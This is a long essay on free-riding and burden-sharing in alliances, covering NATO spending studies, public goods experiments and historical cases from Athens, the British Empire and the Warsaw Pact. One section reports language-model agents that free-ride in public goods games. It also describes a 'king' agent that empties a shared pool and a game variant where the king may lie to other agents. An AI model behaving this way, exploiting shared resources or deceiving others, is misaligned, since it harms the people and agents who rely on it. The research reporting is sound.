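Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was close to a natural experiment, because it was outside the allies' control and affected some of them more than others. In *Contributing to the global public good*, Krüger and Neugart (2026) used it to test the prediction that countries that value a shared benefit more contribute more to it.

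To measure how Russia's seizure of Crimea affected Poland's defence spending, for instance, researchers needed to estimate what Poland would have spent otherwise. The *synthetic control* method makes this estimate from a weighted average of other countries' spending. Suppose that for many years before 2014, a border state's defence spending as a share of GDP closely matched an average of two distant allies' shares, with one weighted 60% and the other 40%. The researcher calculates the same weighted average for later years. If it is 1.3% of GDP in 2022 and the border state actually spends 2.3%, the estimated effect is one percentage point.

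TU Darmstadt's *Turning point by increasing defense expenditures?*, the university's summary of Krüger and Neugart's work, also reports an average of one percentage point for members with a land border with Russia or Ukraine. The two economists compared these countries with stand-ins built from NATO members without such a border. They then compared the members without such a border with stand-ins built from developed countries outside NATO, and found that these members had not cut their defense budgets.

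The result for the border states is strong evidence that danger raises spending. All NATO members had promised to aim for 2% of GDP and had heard the same American complaints, so neither the promise nor the complaints can easily explain a gap between two groups of members. The comparison probably understates the effect of Crimea, because the annexation also alarmed the distant allies, whose reaction is built into the stand-ins. The 2022 figure also includes the first year of the full-scale war.

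The result for the distant allies is weaker evidence against free-riding than it seems. If they were free-riding, they should have cut their budgets a little when Poland and the Baltic states began to spend more. But the border states have small economies, so an extra percentage point of their GDP raised NATO's total spending by only about 2%. By Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimate, that would lower another ally's budget by well under 1% even after 15 years, which is too little for a study of this kind to detect. The pledge to spend 2% of GDP also pushed budgets up, which could have offset any cut.

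The same method can estimate the effect of membership itself if the stand-ins come from outside the alliance. *Estimating the alliance effect* (Stoelinga 2022) compared a small and a large type of NATO member with mixtures of European non-members, starting from 2001, when terrorism became a prominent threat. Both types raised their spending more than they would have outside the alliance, which is the opposite of what free-riding predicts. But NATO went to war in Afghanistan after 2001, and members may have spent more because their allies expected them to take part.

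E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes little consensus among scholars on whether alliances lower military spending. It reports that some researchers find more free-riding when the partner is a democracy, perhaps because democracies are more reliable allies. Vilnius University's *A Quantitative and Causal Analysis of NATO Allies' Defence Spending* outlines a plan to compare countries before and after they joined NATO, and notes that little rigorous causal work exists on this question.

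### The budgets of 2022

Davidson argues that 2022 should have been a perfect year for free-riding. In 2021 the United States had spent more than twice as much on defense as all the other NATO members combined. President Joe Biden repeatedly promised to defend every ally and sent 20,000 more troops to Europe after the invasion, bringing the total to 100,000. European governments also had a good excuse to save money because growth was slowing, interest rates were rising and many of them were deep in debt.

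Yet 16 members spent more in dollars than in 2021, and 12 spent a larger share of their GDP. Lithuania's budget rose from $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion, or from 2.07% to 2.34% of GDP. Seven more governments announced that they would soon increase their shares. Davidson concludes that European allies set their budgets according to the threats they see, and that American actions and criticism matter less than Americans like to think.

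The figures for that year support the conclusion only weakly, because the burden did not rise in most of NATO's 30 members. The argument also relies partly on promises. But the year is a poor test for either side, because governments had passed most of their 2022 budgets before Russia invaded in February, and a strong dollar made many European increases look smaller. The real increases of the following years support Davidson better, because Biden kept giving the same assurances until January 2025.

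Those increases rule out a strong version of the complaint, in which Europeans leave their defence to the United States whatever happens. But they don't show that free-riding had stopped, since even an ally that doubles its budget may still be spending less than it would without allies. Olson and Zeckhauser's model also allows for such increases when the danger is severe.

Researchers can track aid to Ukraine by the month, which gives a more detailed view. In *Burden-Sharing in Action*, Kuokštytė and Kuokstis looked for free-riding in the military and humanitarian aid that NATO and European Union members sent after the invasion. They also found "following", in which governments gave more when neighbours or major allies did, though they acknowledge that this may hold only in the short run. Following is easier to explain when a contribution is public and recent, such as a shipment of tanks,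 and it suggests that concern for reputation can counter the incentive to wait for others.

### When American pressure works

American presidents have tried criticism, threats and actual withdrawals, with differing results. Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024), in *Transatlantic Shakedown*, matched presidents' public statements with NATO's spending data and concluded that negative language about allies' budgets was at best ineffective and might do harm in the long run. Presidents scold the countries that spend least, so criticism and low spending would be linked even if the criticism had no effect, and a study like this has to account for that.

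Threats have a better record under certain conditions. Blankenship argues in a paper for Defense Priorities that the ally must see some chance of abandonment and expect to suffer badly if it happens. The expected suffering matters more, because a country that feels safe can ignore even a large chance of abandonment. A country that borders a much stronger enemy has reason to worry even when the chance is small.

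In 1970, Congress was calling for American troops to come home from Europe. President Nixon used those calls as leverage, telling NATO officials that a greater effort from them would be "quite decisive" in keeping American support for the alliance firm. The allies raised their spending, West Germany most of all. Nixon could present the threat as coming from Congress, which made it believable without requiring him to abandon anyone. He also offered the allies a way to prevent the withdrawal.

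President Jimmy Carter went further with South Korea in the late 1970s and announced that American ground troops would leave. Opposition in Congress and within the administration stopped the plan, but the South Koreans had already begun to spend substantially more on defense. This is about the closest thing to an experiment in which the protector's commitment changes and the threat doesn't, but new intelligence at the time showed that the North Korean army was stronger than the Americans had thought, which could also have raised South Korean spending.

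A protector that actually withdraws does not have to convince its ally that it will, but it would like the ally to arm first, and the ally may delay in the hope that the protector will then have to stay. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, complained that the stronger the pressure for withdrawal became in Washington, the less the allies wanted to enlarge their forces, for fear that doing so would justify further American cuts. An ally that has heard the same threat for years may also decide that it is a bluff.

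These cases come from a biased sample, because Washington chooses whom to press. According to The National Interest extract from Blankenship's book, it presses middle-sized allies hardest, because they are strong enough to contribute something useful but too weak to leave the alliance. If such countries also have more room to increase their budgets, comparing the allies Washington pressed with those it left alone will exaggerate the effect of pressure. Threats and withdrawals are also unlikely to move a government that sees no enemy. Blankenship thinks pressure works best when the ally fears the enemy more than the United States does, because an American departure is then a tolerable risk for Washington but not for the ally.

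### Threat and pressure together

Those conditions describe much of Europe in 2025 and 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the United States and its allies no longer share a view of the Russian threat, and sees growing reasons to doubt the values that once bound them. It also argues that because Washington has neither left NATO nor suspended its participation, some Europeans can still refuse to accept that anything has changed.

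No study has yet separated the effects of the war, American pressure and doubts about American protection on the budgets of these two years, but the dates give a rough indication. NATO's totals imply that the combined burden of Europe and Canada rose from 1.62% in 2021 to about 2.0% in 2024, and then to 2.33% in 2025. So about half the increase came while an American president was reassuring the allies, and half in a single year when his successor was threatening them. Not all of the second half can be credited to threats, because weapons that governments ordered soon after the invasion can take years to arrive and appear in the accounts.

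Ten NATO members reported defence spending just above the 2% target for 2025. A government that sizes its army to meet a danger has no particular reason to stop there. It looks as though pressure brought distant allies such as Spain and Italy up to the target, while fear took Lithuania and Estonia well past it.

The effects of fear and pressure can't always be separated, because each reinforces the other. A threat to leave hardly matters to a country without enemies, and an enemy matters more to a country that expects to face it alone. There may be no way to say how much of Poland's increase is due to Russia and how much to Washington. The Hague target is easier to attribute. Kiratli, in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, reads it as a concession that European leaders made largely to satisfy American demands. But a promise for 2035 is easy to make, and budgets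 will be better evidence.

### Did the low spenders simply see less danger?

The main rival to the free-riding explanation is that European governments spent little on defense between 1990 and 2014 because they saw little threat. Jakobsen's *Is European NATO really free-riding?* cites the political scientist Christopher Fettweis, who describes the cuts of those years as a deliberate response to declining threat. If the allies had mainly been reacting to the United States, they should have spent more when American spending fell during the 1990s, but they cut their budgets too.

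Budgets since 2014 also support this reading. They rose first and most near Russia, as one would expect if governments respond to danger. Jakobsen's own conclusion is cautious and depends on the measure used and the weight given to differences in how countries perceive threats. He also finds some evidence against this reading. People in countries that host American bases are less willing to say they would fight for their country, as one would expect if they were counting on the Americans to do it.

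Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, suggests that allies spent little on defence partly because of a bargain with the United States. During the Cold War, the United States did not want its allies to build nuclear weapons, and they agreed to rely on American ones instead. An ally that gave up the cheapest way of defending itself at its protector's request made a contribution that defence budgets do not show.

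Both sides tend to understate how hard it is to separate the level of danger from the effect of protection. A Dutch minister who saw no threat in 2005 was looking at a Europe that American forces had helped to make safe. If those forces were the reason for the calm, the minister was right about the threat but was also free-riding. If Russia would have left western Europe alone anyway, there was no free-riding.

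As in the lamp example, if the protector left, we could tell free-riders from governments that saw no danger, because only the free-riders would replace some or all of what they had lost. South Korea's response to Carter looks like that of a free-rider. Nobody knows how a country like Spain would respond, because the United States has never left.

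## Laboratory games with unequal players, human and AI

In a laboratory, researchers can make one player richer without changing anything else, which is impossible with a real alliance like NATO. They usually use the *public goods game*, the standard test of whether people will contribute to something everyone shares.

### How the game works

Four players get $20 each. Each decides privately how much to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whatever each paid in. The table shows what happens when each player gives either everything or nothing.

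| Players who give $20 | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $40 | – | $160 |
| 3 | $30 | $50 | $140 |
| 2 | $20 | $40 | $120 |
| 1 | $10 | $30 | $100 |
| 0 | – | $20 | $80 |

Each dollar put in the pot becomes two dollars, which are split equally among the four players, so the player who gave it gets 50 cents back. She loses the other 50 cents whatever the others do, so she always earns the most by giving nothing. But the group gains a dollar on every dollar given, so the four together earn the most when everyone gives everything. Economists call the 50 cents the *marginal per capita return*. Individual and group interests conflict in this way when that return is below $1 but the group's combined return is above $1.

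People usually contribute some of what they have, but not all of it. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the average contribution in a single round at about half of what players have. When the same people play many rounds, the average falls towards zero.

To test whether the small exploit the great, experimenters give one player more money, or multiply her contributions by more than the others'. But the exploitation hypothesis relies on a benefit that matters less as more of it is supplied, and the basic game has no such benefit. In that game, a rich player loses 50 cents on each dollar she contributes, just as a poor one does, so self-interest predicts that neither will give anything. When rich and poor players do give different amounts, the difference shows how they think a burden should be shared.

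### What richer players give

In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) formed nine groups of four. In each group, two players received 25 tokens a round and two received 50, and everyone knew this. They played ten rounds with the same partners. The poorer players gave about as many tokens as the richer ones, so the share of income they gave was 11 percentage points higher. The regression seems to treat the 360 decisions of 36 people as independent, so this difference is probably less certain than it looks.

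Buckley and Croson suspected that players were trying to give equal shares of the total, regardless of income. Someone who had given one token less than the group's average tended to give about half a token more in the next round. That fits their idea, but contributions that vary at random will also tend to move back towards the average.

Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard compared groups with equal and unequal amounts of money in 2016, in an experiment that Sreedhar and colleagues summarise. Players with $20 or $50 gave about the same in both kinds of group. Players with $80 gave much less when their partners had less money than they did than when everyone had $80.

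*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) is the most informative of these studies because it varied both wealth and productivity. The researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair had a total of 100 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity factor and split the result equally between the two. The table lists the richer player first if their wealth differed, and "gain" means earnings above the player's tokens at the start of the round.

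| Pair (tokens × factor) | First player gives | Second player gives | First player's gain | Second player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1.6 and 50 × 1.6 | 36 (72%) | 36 (72%) | 22 | 22 |
| 75 × 1.6 and 25 × 1.6 | 35 (47%) | 14 (54%) | 4 | 26 |
| 50 × 1.9 and 50 × 1.3 | 37 (73%) | 36 (72%) | 22 | 22 |
| 75 × 1.9 and 25 × 1.3 | 55 (73%) | 18 (74%) | 9 | 46 |
| 75 × 1.3 and 25 × 1.9 | 30 (40%) | 16 (63%) | 5 | 19 |

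When the players differed only in money, the rich player gave more tokens but a smaller share of what she had. Whether the poor exploited the rich depends on the measure, as it does in NATO. The rich player provided 72% of the contributions and received half of the benefit, so she overpaid by Olson and Zeckhauser's comparison of costs with benefits. The poor player contributed slightly more as a share of her money, which is the laboratory equivalent of the defence burden.

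Cooperation was weaker in that pair because the rich player had little to gain from it. If both players give everything, their 100 tokens become 160 and each gets 80. Without cooperation, the poor player would have had 25 and the rich player 75, so the rich player gains only 5 a round. If she cheats once, she keeps her 75 and collects 20 from her partner's contribution, for a total of 95, which is 15 more than she gets by cooperating. If her partner then stops giving for good, she loses 5 in each later round. Cheating therefore leaves her better off unless she expects at least three more rounds.

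If the rich player had 90 of the 100 tokens, full cooperation would leave her with only 80, and no threat from the poor player could make her better off cooperating. Hauser and colleagues prove more generally that players cannot sustain full cooperation when one of them holds too much of the total. A rich player can still gain from full cooperation if she is productive enough. One who starts with 75 tokens and whose contributions are multiplied by 1.9 ends with 87.5 under full cooperation, and these pairs gave nearly three-quarters of their tokens. When the rich player was the less productive one, full cooperation would have reduced her 75 tokens to 72.5, and she gave only 40%.

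This is almost the reverse of the alliance model, in which the large country keeps buying defence when its partner stops because the first units are worth more to it than they cost. In this game, a player loses something on every token she gives.

*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) used a game closer to the alliance model to test a prediction by the economists Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that more unequal incomes lead to a larger shared benefit. For example, suppose that each of three players earns the money she keeps multiplied by the total in a shared pot. If each starts with $20, self-interested players would give $5 each, for a pot of $15. If they start with $10, $20 and $30, the poorest would free-ride completely, the middle player would give $3.33, and the richest would give $13.33, which is 80% of a pot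 of $16.67.

In the laboratory, the poor gave more than the theory predicted and the rich gave less. These errors offset each other, which is partly why the theory predicted group totals correctly. Chan, Mestelman and Muller found the same pattern in three-person groups. The poor therefore exploited the rich less than they would have if everyone had acted only from self-interest.

Buckley and Croson review two older studies. Fisher and co-authors gave players equal incomes but different returns from the pot, and players with higher returns gave more. This supports Olson and Zeckhauser's original hypothesis, in which the "larger" ally is the one that values defence more. Rapoport and Suleiman used an all-or-nothing good, which exists only if contributions reach a threshold. Rich and poor players gave the same percentage of their incomes, and unequal groups reached the threshold less often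 than equal ones.

None of these experiments found that wealth alone made people give a larger *share* of their means. A heavy American defence burden therefore needs some explanation other than wealth.

### Punishment and communication

Players can keep contributions high if they can punish one another. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in each round between a group with punishments and rewards and a group without them. A player could spend one token to take three from somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the final rounds about 93% had chosen the group with punishments and rewards, and the average contribution was 18.3 tokens out of 20. People punished others even though punishing is itself open to free-riding, as Gowa pointed out about trade.

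Those players had equal incomes. When incomes differ, a group must first agree on what counts as giving too little. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, found that players punished the poorest members when incomes were hidden. A likely reason is that a player who gives all 10 of her tokens looks stingy beside one who gives 15 of 50.

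Communication has less consistent effects. In an experiment by Isaac and Walker, unequal groups gave less than equal groups even when both could talk. Hackett and co-authors, by contrast, found that open discussion between unequal players raised their earnings from a shared resource. *Heterogeneity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, a follow-up to the 1996 experiment, reports that differences in income or preferences raised contributions, most of all when players did not know one another's payoffs. Whether differing in one of these or in both had the larger effect depended on whether players could communicate. Sreedhar and colleagues cite a review of 71 studies in which simply showing people what others gave raised contributions by about 6%.

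### Language models that free-ride

Researchers now run the same games with large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each player is a separate copy of a model that receives the rules and the history of play as text and replies with a decision.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the Gürerk experiment for groups of seven AI players over 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. The researchers compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. They ran each model five times, except for the two marked in the table.

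| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| **Reasoning** | | |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

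Every reasoning model gave less than every ordinary one. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride". All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas human players handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward.

The study's table doesn't quite support its title, which attributes free-riding to reasoning. Within o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of effort, more reasoning went with higher average contributions, though the top figure comes from a single run. The reasoning models also differed from the others in their training, which may explain part of the gap between them.

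Reasoning does not always lead AI models to free-ride. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, in a repeated game. They cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners, whom a committed free-rider would have exploited, and 18% of the time with extortionate ones.

Reciprocity is harder in a group, where a player can't withhold the shared benefit from just the player who shirked. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places several agents in a shared orchard where apples grow only if somebody cleans, and an agent gives up some of its own earnings to clean. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. After a successful trial, some agents wrote in their notes that they would rely on others to clean. Claude Opus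 5.5 kept the most agents cleaning, but its participation also fell.

### Unequal agents and a dominant one

In the experiments above, every AI player had the same resources. Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the 2016 human experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using one-round games of three players. They ran five games at each endowment level for equal groups and either five or ten for mixed groups (their paper gives both numbers). In equal groups, agents with $20, $50 and $80 gave 39%, 48% and 63% of their money. In mixed groups, they gave 35%, 42% and 44%. Like the human players, the richest agents cut back most when their partners were poorer, although the evidence for that drop is fairly weak with so few games.

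In the mixed groups, the richest agent had 53% of the money and paid about 56% of the pot, which is close to a proportional split and far from the extreme case in which the large player pays for everything.

A difference in how much agents value the outcome can have a sharper effect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a market-like game in which payoffs depend on the sum of the agents' actions. Two agents behaved alike when their valuations were close, even though one of them could have earned more by acting differently. Once the gap grew large enough, both switched abruptly to whatever paid them best. If AI players in a public goods game behaved this way, they would share costs evenly among near-equals and might leave them to the largest player under strong inequality, but a market game alone is not enough evidence for that.

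*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent power over the rest. Four copies of a model draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, so together they can take $60 every round without depleting the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left. In a final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

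Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. Compared with the equal game, the proportion of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. With GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a boss but in none with a king, where it lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The limit on taking evidently affected GPT-5's results more than the order of moves did.

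GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, so ignorance of the rules was not the main problem. Yet as king, it took 96% of what was left and emptied the pool in the first round. GPT-4o was more patient. In a run that lasted to the end, its king took little until the final round, much as Gowa's far-sighted hegemon holds back to protect its future income, and then took a large share. Across the models, pools tended to run out sooner when kings and bosses took more (a correlation of −0.86), but this is partly because of the game's design, since whatever the king takes leaves less in the pool.

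The design comes from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker with 280 people in 70 groups, and each group played once. According to Borah, a king's right to take everything was enough to destroy the cooperation that equal players had achieved.

In this game, the king exploits the weaker players. He has more power to take than they do but no extra means to contribute. The game therefore tests the coercive kind of hegemon that Snidal described, but it cannot show whether weaker agents would leave the cost of protection to a stronger one. The results suggest that a coercive hegemon can ruin what it taxes.

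### From games to governments and deployed systems

A player who gave all 50 tokens in Buckley and Croson's game lost 25 cents. The average bonus in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues was $1.70. Generosity costs little at these stakes, and a finance minister who has to cut pensions to buy tanks may be less generous. The players also face no military threat. These games are better evidence about what voters and officials are likely to find fair than about how much a government will spend.

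The games are also only indirect evidence for the claim that a dominant power's costs keep rising, because the experimenter fixes the cost of a contribution in advance. Players usually contribute less over time. In the pairs with unequal money, contributions fell from 54% of the players' tokens in the first five rounds to 44% in the last five. A generous player who feels exploited can stop contributing and risks only a smaller payment. A protector can be trapped into paying more only if stopping would endanger it as well as its allies.

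With language models, the wording of the prompt can matter more than the incentives. Sreedhar and colleagues had agents play five rounds of a game under different names. In the first round, agents told it was the "Teamwork Game" gave 75% of their money, while those told it was the "Taxation Game" gave 30%, although the rules were identical. The names had a smaller effect in a human experiment, where people gave 60% and 40%. An AI system working for a company or a government would have far more specific instructions than the name of a game, and its readiness to share costs would depend largely on what its owner had asked for.

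Results from one model may not carry over to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models on ten cooperation games, including four-player public goods games with three rates of return, and finds that cooperation varies between companies and model generations. The early reasoning models that free-rode in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how the systems of late 2026 behave.

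*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) provides some evidence that models' play in games predicts how well teams of them carry out scientific tasks. One of its games lets each agent keep its tokens, double them for its own group of four, or multiply them by 1.5 for all ten players. This resembles an ally's choice between its own budget, its alliance and the wider world. But teammates on a scientific task share a goal, while the clients of a dominant AI actor might have rival ones, so a team's success is weak evidence of who would pay for security among rivals.

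## How earlier dominant powers shared or failed to share the cost

States that dominated their partners have tried to make them pay by force, much as an AI "king" in Borah's experiment could take whatever it liked from a shared pool and often emptied it. Athens's navy could reach most of its allies. Britain before 1914 could make India pay but had to ask Canada and Australia to contribute. The Soviet Union kept troops in much of Eastern Europe and had great influence over who governed there. If allies free-ride mainly because their protector can't compel them, these three powers should have got more from their partners than the United States gets from NATO, and the Soviet Union should have got the most.

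### Athens and the allies who paid in cash

Athens took charge of the Delian League in 478 BC. The Greeks had just driven back a Persian invasion, and the cities around the Aegean wanted to continue the war but hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the Athenians decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. The common treasury was on the island of Delos, and the first assessment was 460 talents.

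A talent was 6,000 drachmas of silver. A warship had a crew of about 200, so paying each man a drachma a day cost about a talent a month. The first assessment would have paid the crews of about 57 ships for an eight-month sailing season.

Most of Athens's allies that at first sent ships later paid money instead, because they did not want to serve far from home. Thucydides writes that they "had themselves to blame" for what followed. Athens did more than its fair share of the fighting, but it used the allies' money to enlarge its own fleet. An ally that then tried to leave had neither the resources nor the experience for a war.

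In the joint-product model, a city's own ships helped keep the Persians away, which benefited every member, and gave the city some chance of refusing an Athenian order, which benefited only that city. An ally that paid cash kept the first benefit and gave up the second. The allies' wish to do less of the work therefore allowed Athens to tax them. Money was also easier to check than effort, because the treasurers could count silver, while a city could send a leaky ship with half a crew and blame the weather.

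The later totals are uncertain. A web history, *The Delian League* (2015), gives an assessment of 1,500 talents for 425 BC, during Athens' long war with Sparta. That would be more than three times the original sum, but an assessment is what Athens demanded, and Athens may have received less. The early figures are also disputed. The Athenians gave a fraction of the tribute to the goddess Athena and carved the amounts in stone, and Unz (1985), in *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros*, points out that these records contradict Thucydides' totals.

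Putting down a revolt could cost Athens far more than the rebels had ever paid in tribute. Potidaea, a city in northern Greece, owed 15 talents a year when it revolted in 432 BC, and Athens spent about 2,000 talents besieging it. Potidaea's tribute would have taken 133 years to cover the siege, which therefore made financial sense only as a warning to other allies. Athens did better with the island of Samos, which revolted in 440 BC and had to repay the cost of the war in instalments.

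Gilpin's warning that tribute provokes revolt fits Athens, although tribute also left most rebels too weak to win. But after Athens lost most of its fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, it was much less able to stop revolts, and several important allies rebelled.

### Britain could bill India but had to ask Canada

The Royal Navy protected both India and Britain's self-governing colonies, which allows a comparison between a partner that couldn't refuse to pay and partners that could. Canada, Australia and a few other colonies elected their own parliaments, which set their taxes, while India's government answered to London.

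The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback reconstructed the British Empire's accounts for 1860 to 1912, and Balachandran (1990) reviews their findings in *Imperialism*. Defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year, equal to about a fifth of their savings. Britain spent more per head on defence than France, Germany, the United States and about a dozen other developed countries, while the colonies mostly spent less than comparable independent countries. Davis and Huttenback estimated that Britain would have saved £0.63 per head each year if it had had no empire and had spent as much on defence as France and Germany did.

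They also counted less visible help, such as British guarantees that let colonies borrow more cheaply. This was worth about 10% of the tax bill in the self-governing colonies and 5% in the dependent ones. With such items included, the empire cost £0.95 a head, about two-thirds of it extra defence spending. The self-governing colonies gained more from this than India did.

It is doubtful that India was free-riding. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian politician who sat in the British Parliament in the 1890s, argued that Indians paid twice as large a share of their income in tax as the English. Daunton (2023) quotes his complaint that new government departments in India became "so much new provision for so many more Europeans". Around 1900 the Indian government spent roughly a fifth to a quarter of its revenue on defence, while the Australian and Canadian governments usually spent less than a tenth.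 India was so poor that a heavy burden could look light when measured in pounds per head. Indian taxpayers also maintained troops that fought in Britain's wars in Africa and China.

The self-governing colonies bargained over what they gave. In 1887 the Australian colonies and New Zealand agreed to pay £126,000 a year towards extra warships, on condition that the ships would not leave nearby waters without the colonies' consent. They paid for the part of naval defence they could keep for themselves, much as the joint-product model would predict. In 1902 Australia agreed to pay £200,000 a year, but by then the Royal Navy cost more than £30 million a year.

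Alarm over German shipbuilding led Britain's dominions to offer more for naval defence in 1909. New Zealand paid for a battlecruiser, and Australia decided to build its own fleet. Canada's government later proposed to pay for three battleships, but the Senate blocked the money in 1913.

Offer's *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993) disputes the idea that Britain was wasting its money, and finds that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Offer also argues that the unequal division of costs reflected the different needs of each part of the empire, which is consistent with the economic theory of alliances. Britain traded on every ocean, so it wanted a large navy regardless of what Canada did.

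The two sides disagree sharply about the same budgets partly because the budgets can be compared in several ways. Britain was richer than France or Germany, so an equal share of national income came to more pounds per head. Britain also paid volunteers, while France and Germany drafted young men and paid them very little. The wages those conscripts could have earned elsewhere were part of the cost of defence, but military budgets left them out.

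France is also an imperfect comparison because it had a large empire of its own. Britain's military spending could look reasonable next to France's and still be high because of the colonies. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a free-market think tank in London, argues that Britain and other colonial powers spent more on their armed forces than less imperial neighbours did, and taxed their people much more heavily as a result.

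Peacetime accounts also leave out what the colonies did in wartime. After 1914 India and the self-governing colonies raised well over two million soldiers for a war that had begun in Europe. An auditor in 1912 would probably have listed Australia and Canada as free-riders, yet each lost about 60,000 men by the end of the war. By funding the colonies' defence in peacetime, British taxpayers had in effect bought insurance, though nobody knew beforehand how much military help they would get in return.

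The British did not share the cost equally among themselves either. Davis and Huttenback traced the shareholders of 260 companies and concluded that the upper classes received more from the empire's subsidies than they paid in taxes, at the expense of the middle classes. O'Brien, in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, also finds that the defence burden was divided unequally, both among British taxpayers and between Britain and its empire. Cain (1998), in *Was it Worth Having*, contrasts these writers with Offer and the economic historian Michael Edelstein, who are more willing to believe that the nation as a whole gained.

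A government can go on overpaying to protect an empire for decades without any foreigner exploiting it, if the people at home who profit from that protection have more political influence than those who pay for it. But Davis and Huttenback looked for a link between British members of Parliament's interests and their votes on the empire, and found nothing conclusive.

Half-century averages can't show whether Britain's share was rising. Colonial naval contributions were small but growing, which suggests at least some colonies were starting to pay more by 1914.

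### The Soviet Union paid most of the bill and gave discounts

The Soviet Union and its communist allies in Eastern Europe formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. From 1969 a statute gave Moscow extensive control over the allies' military planning and arms purchases. Yet the CIA's *Non-Soviet Warsaw Pact Defense Costs* (1986) puts the allies' defence burdens at 5% to 8% of GNP and probably falling, against about 15% and rising for the Soviet Union. The Soviet burden was therefore roughly two to three times as heavy. The United States, which could not give its NATO allies orders, carried a burden 1.6 times theirs in 1964 and just over two and a half times theirs in 2014.

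Published communist budgets were unreliable and used artificial prices, so the CIA estimated what it would have cost the United States to equip, man and run the same forces. By this measure, Soviet costs grew by 2.1% a year from 1971 to 1984, while those of the Soviet Union's allies grew by 0.8%. The allies' share of the combined total fell from 18% in 1970 to 15% in 1984 ($42 billion of $278 billion).

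The Soviet Union's share of Warsaw Pact military spending rose, but this added little to its burden. If the allies had still been providing 18% of the same total in 1984, Soviet spending would have been about 3% lower, or about 14.5% of GNP instead of 15%. Even if the allies had doubled their spending and the Soviet Union had cut its own by the amount they added, it would still have spent about 12% of GNP. Most Soviet spending would have continued whatever Poland or Hungary did, because it also paid for nuclear missiles and forces facing China.

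In May 1978, NATO governments agreed to raise military spending by 3% a year after inflation. Soviet leaders responded that November by demanding increases from their own allies. Crane (1987), in *Military Spending in Eastern Europe*, calculated how four countries' reported budgets changed.

| Country | Real growth per year, 1972–78 | Real growth per year from 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 3.2% | 0.3% |
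| East Germany | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Hungary | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Poland | 2.3% | 1.0% |

After the Soviet demand for higher spending, only East Germany's spending grew faster than before. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, publicly denounced the demand after returning home. The spending figures depend on uncertain price indexes. Economic growth was also slowing across the region, so Soviet pressure may have prevented deeper cuts. When Crane allowed for national income, one version of the analysis showed some response to the pressure in East Germany and Hungary, and another showed it only in Czechoslovakia. Neither showed any response in Poland.

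The Soviet Union sold its allies cheap oil while asking them to spend more on weapons. In *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, Vanous and Marrese (1982) compared the prices in Poland's 1980 trade with the Soviet Union and with the West. Poland paid 52% less for Soviet crude oil than for Western supplies, and 18% less for cotton. It charged the Soviet Union 25% more for coal than it charged Western buyers, and 149% more for fishing trawlers. Vanous and Marrese estimated that such prices gave Eastern Europe a subsidy averaging $5.8 billion a year from 1974 to 1978, and more after that.

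Suppose the Soviet Union trades a shipment of oil for a Polish machine, and the two countries price both at the same number of rubles. If the oil would sell for $200 in the West and the machine for $100, the Soviet Union has given Poland a $100 subsidy. The price of oil is easy to look up, but Western firms seldom bought such machines, so their value is partly a guess. If the machine was worth $150, the subsidy was only $50.

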